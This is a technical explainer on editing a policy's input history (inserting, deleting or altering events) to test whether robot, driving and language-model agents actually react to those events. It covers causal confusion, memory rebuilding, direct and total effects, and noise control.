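# Editing a policy's input history to test whether it reacts to events

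## Policies that act on a history, and what it means to react to an event

In machine learning, a policy is a trained system that maps what it has observed and done so far to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. Examples include robot controllers, game-playing programs, driving systems and language models that operate software. Many policies act on a record of the past as well as on the present moment. To find out whether a policy reacts to an event, an experimenter can insert, delete or alter that event in the record on which the policy is about to act, and check whether the action changes. For example, the experimenter may want to know whether a robot that leaves a building after an alarm leaves because of the alarm.

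At each time step $t$ the policy receives an observation $o_t$ (a camera image, joint angles, a line of text) and produces an action $a_t$. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) denotes the history at step $t$ by $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$ and the policy by $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of each action given that history. The history matters when the current observation lacks information needed to choose the right action. For instance, a single frame from a car's front camera does not show how fast the car ahead is moving. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has 16 robot tasks built around such cases, where identical observations can arise from different histories yet require different actions.

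### How a policy carries its past

The simplest way to give a policy a history is a frame stack, which joins the last few observations into a single input. Four frames are enough to capture the motion of objects in Atari video games (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Sliding Windows*), but the policy can't see any observation older than those in the stack.

A recurrent network instead keeps an internal state, a fixed-size list of numbers that it updates with each new observation. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, put a recurrent layer into a network that had played Atari games from stacked frames. The altered network matched the original's performance while receiving only one frame at a time.

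Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, take a long input and use an operation called attention to compute how much weight to give each part of it for each output. A language-model agent's input is the transcript of what it has read and written. Other designs add a separate memory store, which may hold short written notes or visual features. Dai and colleagues compared 14 memory designs on one robot model and found that none was best at every task. Written notes did best at counting, and stored visual features mattered most where timing and motion were critical.

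A policy may receive past observations and still make little use of them. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) examined vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One model, Octo-Small, receives the current and previous frames. A linear readout of its internal activations recovered a good deal about the previous frame ($R^2$ up to 0.398), but almost nothing that the current frame did not already contain (at most 0.019). To test the model's reliance on the past, they replaced the activations for the previous frame with those from another episode. Octo-Small's reliance rose significantly above its undisturbed level only when they blacked out the current frame entirely. In a second model, CronusVLA, the same blackout lowered reliance on the past.

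### An alarm in a corridor

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. A robot rolls along a corridor and may hear an alarm at step 3. A lamp flashes at steps 4 and 5 if and only if the alarm sounded. At step 6 the corridor is dark and quiet again, and the robot either leaves by a side door or carries on. It has rolled forward until then in every episode, so its position and view at step 6 are the same whether or not an alarm sounded. Any systematic difference in what it does next must come through its history.

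The published task most similar to the alarm corridor is the T-maze, a standard memory task. In the passive version that Nangue Tasse and colleagues use, the agent sees a coloured cue at the start, passes along a grey corridor and reaches a junction where the correct turn depends on the cue's colour. The alarm corridor adds a lamp, which leaves a second trace in the history that never appears without the first.

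An event here is a specified change in the world that happens at a particular time and leaves a trace in the history. Shchendrigin and colleagues measure the gap between an informative event and the decision that depends on it as $\xi = t_r - t_e - \Delta t + 1$, where the event begins at $t_e$ and lasts $\Delta t$ steps, and the decision is made at $t_r$. If the alarm lasts one step, its gap is $6 - 3 - 1 + 1 = 3$. The lamp's gap is $6 - 4 - 2 + 1 = 1$. A policy with a stack of three frames would receive steps 4, 5 and 6, so the lamp could influence its choice directly but the alarm could not.

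### Three claims in one sentence

"The robot reacts to the alarm" can mean at least three things.

Reacting to an event can mean that the action *follows* the event. For example, in recorded episodes, the robot leaves more often after an alarm than without one. Anyone with the logs can check this by counting episodes.

Reacting to an event can mean that the action *depends* on the event. If the alarm had been absent from this history, the robot would have acted differently, or with different probabilities. Editing the history is an attempt to test this claim about a case that did not occur.

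Reacting to an event can also mean that the dependence is a *learned reaction*, one the policy acquired by training on alarms and what came after them. Dependence alone does not establish this. A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet its output will generally change when an alarm enters its input. A trained network may also change its action because the edited input is unlike anything in its training data.

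Dependence on history also doesn't make a response appropriate. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, gave a robot policy pairs of different histories leading to the same present, in a task where the history determined which tray was correct. The robot's movement changed with the history in all 24 pairs, but its choice of tray never did.

### Why recordings leave dependence open

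An event and an action may share a cause. Suppose the alarm sounds mostly when there is smoke in the corridor, and the robot has learned to turn away from smoke it saw at step 2. In the logs, the robot will then turn away more often when the alarm sounds, even though the alarm doesn't affect its action. The policy acts only on its history, so that history must include the smoke. With enough recordings, an analyst could therefore compare smoky episodes with and without an alarm to help determine whether the alarm matters.

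The lamp prevents that comparison because no episode in this corridor contains the alarm without the lamp, or the lamp without the alarm. A policy could leave if there was an alarm, if there was a lamp, if there was either, or only if there were both, and the logs would be the same in all four cases. Collecting more episodes would not help. Distinguishing the four policies requires a history that the corridor cannot produce. It also requires deciding whether to delete the lamp's flashes along with the alarm. Deleting only the alarm measures a direct effect, while deleting both measures a total effect.

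An action can also follow an event without depending on it at the moment of choice when the policy repeats its previous action. If we change the example so that the robot can start turning towards the door at step 4, a robot that tends to repeat itself will leave at step 6 because it was already leaving. Whether the alarm or a chance jolt started the turn, the policy uses its own previous action at step 6.

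### Causal confusion and copycat policies

Researchers first met both problems in imitation learning, where a policy learns by predicting what an expert did in recorded demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) compares two driving policies, one that sees the road and the dashboard and one that sees the road with the dashboard masked. An indicator on the dashboard lights up as soon as the driver brakes. The policy that can see it learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recordings very well but is useless on the road, where the light comes on only after braking. In the paper's analysis, the previous state and action are a common cause of what the policy observes now and what the expert does now, so features that have no bearing on the expert's decision still correlate with it.

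To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in several standard control tasks and Atari games. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data, but those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the expert better than the one that didn't, but played worse. They also cite earlier driving experiments in a video game, where a policy given the car's past path fitted held-out demonstrations better than one without it but had a collision score of 6.49, compared with 3.38. A policy can therefore predict recorded actions accurately even if it has learned the wrong cause. They also note that one could settle the question for the expert by switching the brake light on or off by hand and seeing whether the driver brakes.

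Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, isolated the most common way a policy fails to react to events, which is by repeating the expert's last action. For example, a recording shows a car waiting at a red light and driving off when the light turns green. A policy that only repeats the last action gets every step right except the one where the light changes, but when it drives by itself it never starts. Wen and colleagues expect copying wherever the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from the history.

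They looked for it in six simulated control tasks by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. In every task the imitator was more predictable than the expert. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the imitator. More predictable imitators tended to earn less reward. But this measure comes from recordings, and an imitator that just moves more smoothly than its expert would also score as predictable. Their remedy provides better support. They trained policies whose internal features hid the previous action, except for what it shared with the next one, and performance improved significantly across a range of tasks.

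Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, rejected the causal diagnosis. They pointed out that the supposed common cause is fully visible in the data, so strictly speaking there is no confounding. With unlimited demonstrations covering every situation, and a policy class able to represent the expert, plain imitation would find the right rule. They attribute the failure to feedback instead. The policy brakes once by mistake, the mistake enters its next input, and it keeps braking, drifting into situations the expert never demonstrated. The disagreement matters for choosing a remedy but makes little difference when testing a finished policy, because in both accounts the policy relies on a feature that predicts actions in the recordings and fails elsewhere. The alarm corridor violates the condition that demonstrations cover every situation.

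### What newer policies do with their past

Whether a policy copies its past actions depends on how it produces new ones. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test on two kinds of robot policy. Regression policies, which output one best guess, were again more predictable from their past actions than the expert. Diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a movement, were less predictable than the expert, with a predictability ratio roughly 10 to 100 times weaker. A tester therefore cannot assume that a policy with a long history is copying its past actions.

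Researchers disagree about whether longer histories harm performance. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Memory Policy*, found that a diffusion policy with 120 steps of history did significantly worse than one with 16 steps, or with none, on tasks that need no memory. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained close to 200 policies and found that most of the loss disappeared with a suitable architecture and enough demonstrations. They concluded that earlier work had overstated the problem. In their tasks, a robot had to move a block to the centre and later return it to where it started. Policies with long histories that handled the block successfully usually also chose the right place, so the failures were mostly in manipulation, not memory. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues add that nobody has rigorously established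 how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

The older pattern persists elsewhere. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes driving systems that take a shortcut by planning from the car's own speed and motion instead of the scene outside. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), models pack a fast-food order. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one first. The models learned to pack the fries when they saw one burger left, without tracking which steps they had completed.

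Language-model agents also copy moves from their history. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), models given constructed histories of 2 to 10 past moves often chose the most frequent move, even when it had a low reward and the history contained a better one. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that agents imitate their own earlier responses, and that in the same state they do so more strongly when the context is longer.

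Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, attribute much of the trouble in robots to limited coverage of possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrations contain only a tiny share of them. In one of their tasks, a robot enters a seven-digit code and has to remember how many buttons it has pressed. The researchers could read the count accurately from the policy's internal features during expert episodes, but much less accurately during the policy's own attempts. They then trained the policy to represent the count. Accuracy improved on expert episodes but fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own attempts, and the success rate dropped from about 56% to 19%. A policy can thus track an event correctly in familiar histories but lose track of it in unfamiliar ones. This is a problem for a method that tests policies on edited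 histories, which may be unfamiliar to them.

An experiment in *WorldToken* (2026) shows how this can distort a test. Robot policies trained on ten steps of history succeeded less often when their input was cut to five, two or one. Separate policies trained on short histories from the start recovered much of the lost success, and those trained and tested on five steps did best. Much of the original drop therefore came from the mismatch between the long-history policies' training and their shortened input, rather than from the loss of information the task required.

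## How events are inserted, deleted and altered in a history

To test whether the robot in the corridor leaves because of the alarm, an experimenter first chooses the decision to test, here the one at step 6. The experimenter then holds constant what the policy receives at that step and edits the past, for example by removing the alarm from step 3. After rebuilding any memory the policy has formed so that it reflects the edited past, the experimenter queries the policy again and compares the new action with the old one. The choices made at each step can affect the result.

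### Choosing the decision and fixing the present

The event should be over by the time the policy chooses an action, as it is at step 6. Otherwise, a change in action could come from the current observation.

Experimenters should also choose which decision to test before they see how the policy responds. Otherwise they could search the recordings for moments when the action happens to change. Zhang and colleagues choose test moments from a robot's ordinary episodes using a rule that they fix in advance and that doesn't depend on outcomes. They also decide beforehand how long to observe the policy after the edit, whether for a set number of steps, one chunk of actions or the rest of the task.

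An early test of a driving policy changed the past and present in its input together. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a policy on top-down drawings of the road, including a map that shows stop signs. A sequence of frames shows where other vehicles are and have recently been, and a trail of points marks the car's own past positions. They ran the policy in simulation on 20 scenarios with and without stop signs, and on 20 with and without other vehicles. It behaved correctly in all of them, and they concluded that it had learned to respond to stop signs and stopped vehicles.

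Drawn inputs are easy to edit cleanly, because leaving out a vehicle's box leaves ordinary road behind. But the stop sign belongs to a fixed map, and removing a vehicle erases it from the current frame as well as from earlier ones. The test therefore supports the claim that the policy depends on signs and vehicles, but can't show whether it used its record of the past. Bansal and colleagues worried that a policy might learn to stop at a sign only when the trail of its own past positions shows the car already slowing down, which is the copying problem again. They therefore hid the whole trail except the current position in half of the training examples. If an experimenter deletes a sign after the car has begun to brake, the trail still shows the braking, just as the lamp's flashes stay when only the alarm is deleted.

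*SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a vision-language-action model that takes sampled video of the past directly as its history, up to a minute of it in many tasks. The model writes one sentence describing its current sub-task, such as picking up a cube for the third time. The video can influence the robot's movements only through the internal activations behind that sentence. In their tests, Yin and colleagues changed only the past video and regenerated the output, keeping the model, the instruction, the current observation and the robot's state the same.

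### Deleting an event

Removing the alarm from step 3 leaves a gap, which the experimenter can mask, close up or fill. Masking replaces the alarm with a blank or makes the network's attention skip that step. Closing the gap shortens the history, so the lamp now flashes at steps 3 and 4 and the robot seems to have travelled for less time. Filling the gap inserts something neutral, such as a quiet stretch of corridor from another episode.

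This choice can affect the accuracy of text classifiers. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of an input's tokens (words or parts of words) at random and compared five ways of doing so. The classifiers stayed most accurate when attention skipped the removed tokens or when a special mask token replaced them. Replacing tokens with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token, and closing the gaps lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than skipping. When Hase and colleagues included such deletions in training, the differences almost disappeared.

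The remaining method filled the gaps with likely words from a language model. It was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising if plausible filler is the least disruptive. One possible reason is that a filler word may point to a different answer, which lowers accuracy even though the text reads naturally.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) describes this kind of filling in detail. The method tries many candidate words in the gap and averages the classifier's outputs, weighting each candidate by its probability given the rest of the text. Applied to the alarm, with $h_{-3}$ for the history without step 3 and $\tilde{o}$ for a candidate observation, the calculation would be

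$$\pi(a \mid h_{-3}) = \sum_{\tilde{o}} \pi(a \mid \tilde{o}, h_{-3})\, p(\tilde{o} \mid h_{-3}).$$

In the corridor, this would not work if the lamp's flashes were still in the history. Given the flashes, only an alarm could have happened at step 3, so an accurate model of the corridor would produce the alarm again. To delete the alarm, the experimenter has to use less probable filler or remove the flashes too.

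Because the choice of deletion method is arbitrary, some researchers use several. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over three ways of deleting a token: closing the gap, skipping the token in attention, and inserting a mask token. For a policy, reporting each method separately would be more informative, since an average can hide that the action changed under only one of them.

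Yin and colleagues masked stretches of video by greying them out. In one task, a robot covered coloured blocks with identical lids and later had to uncover them in a set order. When they masked the frames showing where the red block went, the robot chose the wrong lid. In a second task, the robot had to remember a colour, and it chose the wrong one when the frames showing the cue were masked. Masking irrelevant frames changed nothing in either task, which suggests that the grey frames alone did not cause the errors.

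Yin and colleagues made their most precise deletion in a counting task, where the robot picks up and puts down an object a set number of times. Masking one completed pick changed the model's sentence from "the fourth time" to "the third time", and the robot made one extra pick. Masking a similar stretch with no pick in it did not change the count. Confusion from missing video would be unlikely to produce an error of exactly one. Yin and colleagues give no trial counts or rates for any of their edits to past events, so these cases show that the model can respond this way but not how often it does.

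Cutting off the oldest part of the history also deletes events. In the lid task, the covering happened about 25 seconds before the decision. The model succeeded with 30 seconds of video but failed with 15. This result is weaker evidence about the covering, because the cut also removes everything else from that period and shortens the input, which can harm a policy even when nothing important is missing.

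### Inserting an event

Inserting an event either replaces part of the history or makes it longer. To put an alarm into a quiet episode, the experimenter could overwrite step 3 with the same step from an episode that had an alarm. This keeps every other step in place but discards the robot's original observation at step 3. The replacement fits because the robot is always at the same point in the corridor at that step. On a real robot, a frame from another episode may show the arm or the objects in a slightly different position, and the policy could react to the change in position.

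Inserting a step instead of overwriting one keeps the original observations but moves the later ones, and if the policy accepts only a fixed number of steps, the oldest drops out. The new step may also disrupt how the policy tracks time. SimpleMemVLA's input includes a written timestamp for each short group of frames. Setting all the timestamps to zero had no effect on the lid task but substantially reduced success in a task that required counting button presses. Shuffling the frames made the model fail at both tasks. An insertion that shifts later frames could therefore change the action through timing alone, regardless of the event inserted.

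With a simulator, the experimenter can avoid splicing by sounding the alarm in the simulated corridor and running the rest of the episode from there.

### Altering an event

An alteration keeps an event in the history but changes its content, its time, its place in the order or its connection to something else. Yin and colleagues changed the content of events using donor frames, which are frames taken from another episode. In one test, they replaced the video in which a lid covered the red block with donor video in which a different lid covered it, and the robot chose the lid in the donor video. When they replaced a magenta cue with a red one, the robot grasped the red block. In a third task, the robot has to copy a demonstrated pattern of moves. When they swapped a demonstration that began with a forward move for one that began with a move to the right, the robot moved right.

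For the lid and pattern tasks, Yin and colleagues also inserted donor frames with the same content as the original, and the robot's behaviour stayed the same. Those frames also came from another episode, so splicing alone doesn't seem to explain the changes in behaviour. They state that neither the spliced histories nor those with a masked event appeared in training.

An alteration can be more informative than a deletion because the tester can predict a particular new action from it. *T2Mem* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) compared the two on a robot policy that watches objects disappear from view and must later choose the right one of three. The test used 50 pairs of episodes with different correct answers. The policy received its own memory of the demonstration, the memory from the other episode in the pair, or an empty memory, with 300 trials per condition.

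- With the correct memory, the policy succeeded in all 300.
- With an empty memory it succeeded in 101, which is about what guessing would give.
- With the conflicting memory it succeeded in 1.

If the donor memory had only confused the policy, the policy should have guessed correctly about 100 times. It succeeded once, so the conflicting memory steered it away from the correct object almost every time. This experiment replaced the memory of a whole demonstration, so it doesn't show which event in it mattered.

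### Changing how records belong together

Some histories are lists of records instead of video. For example, a language-model agent may keep a log of the strategies it has tried and their scores. In *REPLAYLENS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed four edits to distinguish between the ways an agent could use such a log.

Suppose strategy A scored 0.9 and strategy B scored 0.1, and the log lists A first. An agent that chooses A next may be following the scores, choosing whichever strategy comes first in the log, or preferring the name A. All three rules give the same answer on the original log.

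*Outcome reassignment* swaps the scores and leaves the names in place. *Pair transport* moves each name and its score together to a new position. *Consistent renaming* gives the strategies new names in both the log and the menu the agent chooses from. *Key-slot reassignment* moves the names and leaves the scores in place, which changes both the order of the names and the score attached to each. In the example, where the name-based rule picks the alphabetically first name, each rule produces a different pattern of choices across these edits.

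| Edit | Log after the edit | Rule: highest average score | Rule: first record | Rule: first name in the alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 0.9, B 0.1 | A | A | A |
| Outcome reassignment | A 0.1, B 0.9 | B | A | A |
| Pair transport | B 0.1, A 0.9 | A | B | A |
| Consistent renaming (A becomes Z, B becomes Y) | Z 0.9, Y 0.1 | Z, formerly A | Z, formerly A | Y, formerly B |
| Key-slot reassignment | B 0.9, A 0.1 | B | B | A |

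No single edit separates all three rules. Outcome reassignment distinguishes the score-based rule from the other two, and pair transport does the same for the position-based rule. Key-slot reassignment is harder to interpret because an agent could switch to B for either reason.

### Rebuilding the memory

A recurrent policy acts on its internal state, $m_t = f(m_{t-1}, o_t)$, so editing a recorded observation has no effect unless the state is recomputed. Suppose an alarm sounds at step 3. It enters the state $m_3$, and the states at steps 4, 5 and 6 are computed from $m_3$ onward. If the experimenter replaces $o_3$ in the recording but keeps $m_6$, the action will be the same as before, because the policy does not process the recording again. To delete the alarm, the experimenter must go back to $m_2$, feed in a quiet observation to get a new $m_3$, and run the network forward over the remaining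 steps.

Nor can the experimenter usually find the alarm inside $m_6$ and take it out. The policy built by Liu and colleagues stores its history in the weights of small networks, which it adjusts a little after an observation:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t \nabla_W \mathcal{L}(W_t; x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the new input, $\eta_t$ the size of the adjustment and $\mathcal{L}$ the error that the adjustment reduces. These weights amount to about 9.5 million numbers, and none of them belongs to a particular moment. But the weights return to the same starting values at the beginning of every episode, so an experimenter can rebuild them by running the policy over the edited input from the start. The policy reads its memory before updating it, so an edited observation affects decisions through memory only from the next one onwards.

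With this kind of memory, an event can also be deleted by leaving the video intact and having the policy skip some memory updates. Liu and colleagues allowed eight updates either before or after the objects disappeared from view. The policy succeeded in 76.67% of trials with the early updates and 20.67% with the late ones. Because the number of updates was the same, the difference must come from what the policy could observe in each period. Turning off all updates reduced success by 41 to 83 percentage points across three tasks.

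Edits also need care when a policy keeps its whole history as input. To save time, SimpleMemVLA processes old video while the robot is moving and stores the intermediate results. The results stored for later frames already contain information from earlier ones, so an edit makes everything stored after it out of date. Of the 32 layers in SimpleMemVLA's underlying model, 24 also carry a running summary of the entire input, much as a recurrent network does.

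If a separate program decides what to store, the history has to be edited before that program reads it. Xu and colleagues tested four memory designs that could each hold 16 records and passed up to eight to a language model. One design discarded the oldest arrivals when it was full. Reordering the records changed the text this design retrieved in all 64 cases, but did not change the text the other three retrieved. In a later test on new histories, reordering changed the model's decisions at a rate of 0.570 with this design, compared with 0.003 with one that stored averages. An experimenter who edited only the retrieved text would have missed this effect.

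Rebuilding the memory can also reveal differences that ordinary tests miss. Xu and colleagues trained two kinds of memory to identify which of four actions had the largest total score, after subtracting 0.5 from each score. One was additive, so its state was a sum over records,

$$S = s_0 + \sum_t \phi(k_t, u_t),$$

where $k_t$ is the action's name and $u_t$ its score. The other was a recurrent network with a state of 16 numbers. They trained five pairs independently and tested each on 96 new histories. In every pair, the two memories led to the same decisions on the original histories, and also when both were empty.

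Xu and colleagues then moved intact records to new positions, which leaves every total the same. The additive memory's decisions never changed, because a sum doesn't depend on order. The recurrent memory's decisions changed in 54% to 80% of cases, depending on the pair, which shows that a memory can learn to depend on order even though the task gives it no reason to.

The cause of that dependence is less clear. The training histories always grouped each action's eight records together, so a rearrangement that breaks up the groups is unlike anything the network had learned from. Xu and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on shuffled histories. Moving records affected this network less, but it didn't meet their standard for having learned the task, so the result doesn't show whether the original networks were reacting to order or to unfamiliar input.

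### Querying the policy again

Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so two queries may give different answers even without an edit. Where experimenters control the policy, they can use the same random numbers both times, as Liu and colleagues did in their memory swaps. With a language model that runs on a company's servers, this may not be possible. Xu and colleagues therefore queried the model twice under each condition. For two conditions $c$ and $e$, this gives four pairs made up of one choice from each condition. Let $B$ be the fraction of those pairs that differ. Let $W_c$ be 1 if the two choices under $c$ differ and 0 if they match, and define $W_e$ in the same way. Their measure is then

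$$T = B - \frac{W_c + W_e}{2},$$

which is the disagreement between conditions minus the average disagreement within one. A model that picks at random between two options will disagree with itself half the time in both comparisons, so $T$ averages zero.

In one test of this method, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to choose among four ways of selecting data to train a classifier. Its log contained 24 earlier choices with their scores, and there were 48 sets of logs. Outcome reassignment gave a change of 0.807 and key-slot reassignment gave 0.766, while pair transport and consistent renaming both gave 0.000. In every case, including those with swapped scores, the model chose the option with the highest average score. The logs were designed so that other simple rules, such as following the most recent record, would often give different answers.

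When Xu and colleagues removed the scores from the log, consistent renaming produced a change of 0.125 for descriptive names and about zero for meaningless labels, so the names had some influence that the scores had masked. Other models also responded more to swapped scores than to moved records, but a small open model, Qwen3-8B, changed 15.4% of its decisions when intact records moved, compared with at most 1.7% for three versions of GPT-5.6. The tests used different procedures, so these figures don't show that smaller models depend more on order.

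The experimenter must also choose which output to compare. SimpleMemVLA's sentence about its sub-task is easy to read but doesn't contain all the information that affects the robot's movements. When Yin and colleagues deleted the word naming the target, so that the sentence was the same at every decision, the robot still uncovered the blocks in the right order. Comparing only the sentences could therefore miss a change in action.

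The measured effect of an edit can also depend on when behavior is compared. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra received a log of eight earlier trials, ran three new ones and then submitted a design for a classifier. Swapping scores in the log changed its first new trial at a rate of 0.708 and its final submission at a rate of 0.875. The new trials did not correct for the false scores, and the average final score fell from 0.618 to 0.359, below the 0.443 that a random search achieved from the same swapped log.

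In a second experiment, the model fixed bugs using a log of earlier patches and their test results. Swapping the scores in the log changed its first choice in 60.4% of cases but its final patch in only 16.7%, and the score on hidden tests fell from 1.000 to 0.875. The size of the measured response therefore depends on whether the experimenter looks at the first choice or the final patch.

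## What the change in action measures

Deleting only the alarm from the corridor robot's history shows whether the robot uses the record of the alarm itself. Regenerating the later history, which here also removes the lamp's flashes, shows what the robot would have done if the alarm had never sounded. The two tests can give very different numbers for the same robot.

### Direct and total effects

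Let $e$ be 1 if the history contains the event and 0 if it doesn't. Let $z_1$ be the later history that follows the event, and $z_0$ the later history that follows when the event doesn't happen. Write $p(e, z)$ for the probability that the policy takes the action of interest. For a recording that contains the event, the two effects are

$$\text{total} = p(1, z_1) - p(0, z_0), \qquad \text{direct} = p(1, z_1) - p(0, z_1).$$

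If chance affects what follows the event, the experimenter averages over the later histories that could have followed.

Suppose the robot leaves at step 6 with these probabilities:

| History | Probability of leaving |
|---|---|
| Alarm and lamp | 0.90 |
| Lamp alone | 0.70 |
| Alarm alone | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

The total effect of the alarm is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Deleting only the alarm lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.70, a direct effect of 0.20. Deleting the lamp as well lowers it to 0.05, which accounts for the other 0.65.

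An experimenter who starts from a quiet recording gets a different split. Inserting only the alarm raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.40, a direct effect of 0.35, and then adding the lamp raises it by another 0.50. The total is still 0.85, but the alarm's direct effect is 0.35 instead of 0.20 because the alarm adds more when the lamp is not already in the history. A reported direct effect is therefore incomplete without the later history that the experimenter held fixed.

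Epidemiologists studied the same problem with treatments and side effects. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes the question of how much giving up smoking affects heart attacks other than through high blood pressure. In 1992 Robins and Greenland defined a "pure" direct effect, which leaves the intermediate variable at the value it would have had without the treatment, and showed that this effect and a matching indirect effect add up to the total effect. In the corridor, the direct effect is 0.35 and the indirect effect is 0.50.

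Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls this a natural direct effect and contrasts it with a controlled one, where the experimenter sets the value of the intermediate variable. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that needs aspirin to work. If the patient gets the drug but takes no aspirin, as they would without treatment, the drug has no effect, so the natural direct effect is zero. If the experimenter holds aspirin at a higher dose, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero. In a linear system the direct effect would be the same at every dose, but there is no reason to expect a neural network to be linear.

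Natural effects are hard to measure in people because, as Pearl notes, the researcher would have to test the same patients with and without the treatment. An experimenter can easily make this kind of comparison on a trained policy with fixed weights by querying it on one history, editing the history and querying it again.

The direct effects can also separate the four rules that recordings from the corridor could not. If the robot follows its rule without exception, the edits change its action (1) or leave it alone (0) as follows:

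| The robot leaves if there was | Delete alarm and lamp | Delete only the alarm | Insert only the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| an alarm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| either | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The total effect is the same for all four rules, while the pair of direct effects is different for each rule. But measuring the direct effects requires histories that the corridor never produces, so the robot may be reacting to how unusual those histories are.

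Experimenters can hold a language-model agent's later history fixed in the same way. *CITECHOICE* (2026) changes either a document's text or its position among the search results, then replays a search agent's whole conversation with live search switched off. Before each query, a program compares the edited transcript with the original and stops the trial if anything else has changed. Because the agent can't search again, the test doesn't measure any effect the change would have had through later searches.

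### Distributions, choices and whole episodes

If the experimenter can read the policy's probabilities, a distance between the two action distributions uses all of them. One common choice is the total variation distance, which adds up the changes in probability over all actions and halves the sum:

$$D(h, h') = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \left| \pi(a \mid h) - \pi(a \mid h') \right|.$$

With two actions, the change in action equals the absolute change in the probability of leaving. It doesn't show whether the robot leaves more or less often after an alarm, so the experimenter should also report which actions became more likely.

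A robot arm's actions are continuous movements, and experimenters often compare the average movement before and after the edit. The average can stay the same even when the policy's behavior changes. For example, a policy that swerves left or right with equal probability has the same average movement as one that goes straight ahead.

Comparing only the most probable action is simpler but less sensitive. Deleting the alarm lowers the corridor robot's probability of leaving from 0.90 to 0.70, but leaving is still the most probable action, so the deletion seems to have no effect. Inserting the alarm into a quiet history also seems to have no effect, because the probability of leaving is then 0.40 and the robot still usually carries on. This measure misses both direct effects and shows the total effect as a complete reversal.

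The experimenter can also let the episode continue after the edit and compare the outcomes. The policy's later decisions and the environment's responses can enlarge a small change in action or cancel a large one. In the bug-fixing test described earlier, swapping the scores changed GPT-6 Astra's first choice much more often than its final patch.

### Separating the edit from chance

Suppose the experimenter can't read the robot's probabilities and sees only what it does. Two independent queries on the original history, where the robot leaves with probability 0.90, disagree 18% of the time. Two queries on the history without the alarm disagree 42% of the time. One query on each disagrees 34% of the time, which is only 4 percentage points more than the 30% average disagreement within the two histories.

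The remaining 0.04 is the square of the true effect, 0.20. This holds generally for two actions with probabilities $p$ and $q$:

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\right] = (p-q)^2.$$

The measure Xu and colleagues used for their log edits has this form, so it understates small effects. For the total effect of 0.85, it would give about 0.72.

Using the same random numbers for both histories reduces the noise in the comparison. Suppose the robot draws a number between 0 and 1 and leaves if the number is below its probability of leaving. With a shared draw, the two actions differ only when the number falls between 0.70 and 0.90. This happens 20% of the time, which equals the direct effect, and a history compared with itself never shows a difference. Estimating this effect with a standard error of 0.10 takes about 16 pairs of queries with shared draws, or 30 with independent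 ones.

The change in action measures the effect of the edit only if the experimenter fixes every source of randomness. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested a robot policy in a deterministic simulator. Three runs from the same simulator seed gave inconsistent outcomes on 39% to 60% of seeds, depending on the task. When the policy's sampling seed was also fixed, three repeats agreed on all 100 seeds tested, so the inconsistency had come entirely from the policy's sampling.

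Sharing random numbers between two runs reduces noise less as the runs diverge. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulated fire in which an experimenter can save any moment, along with the state of the random-number generator, and replay it with one firefighter's action changed. Each firefighter has 20 possible actions. Even with 256 replays of each action to the end of the episode, all using shared random numbers, the results were too noisy to rank the actions.

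Language-model agents' actions vary a good deal between runs even without an edit. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require searching several documents. Ten identical runs produced, on average, between 2.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 4.2 (Llama 3.1 70B) distinct action sequences. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, found similar variation in a deployed assistant for product documentation. The assistant found the correct page at least once in ten runs for 69.4% of questions, but in all ten for only 50.9%. When two runs gave different answers, they most often first differed in how they searched.

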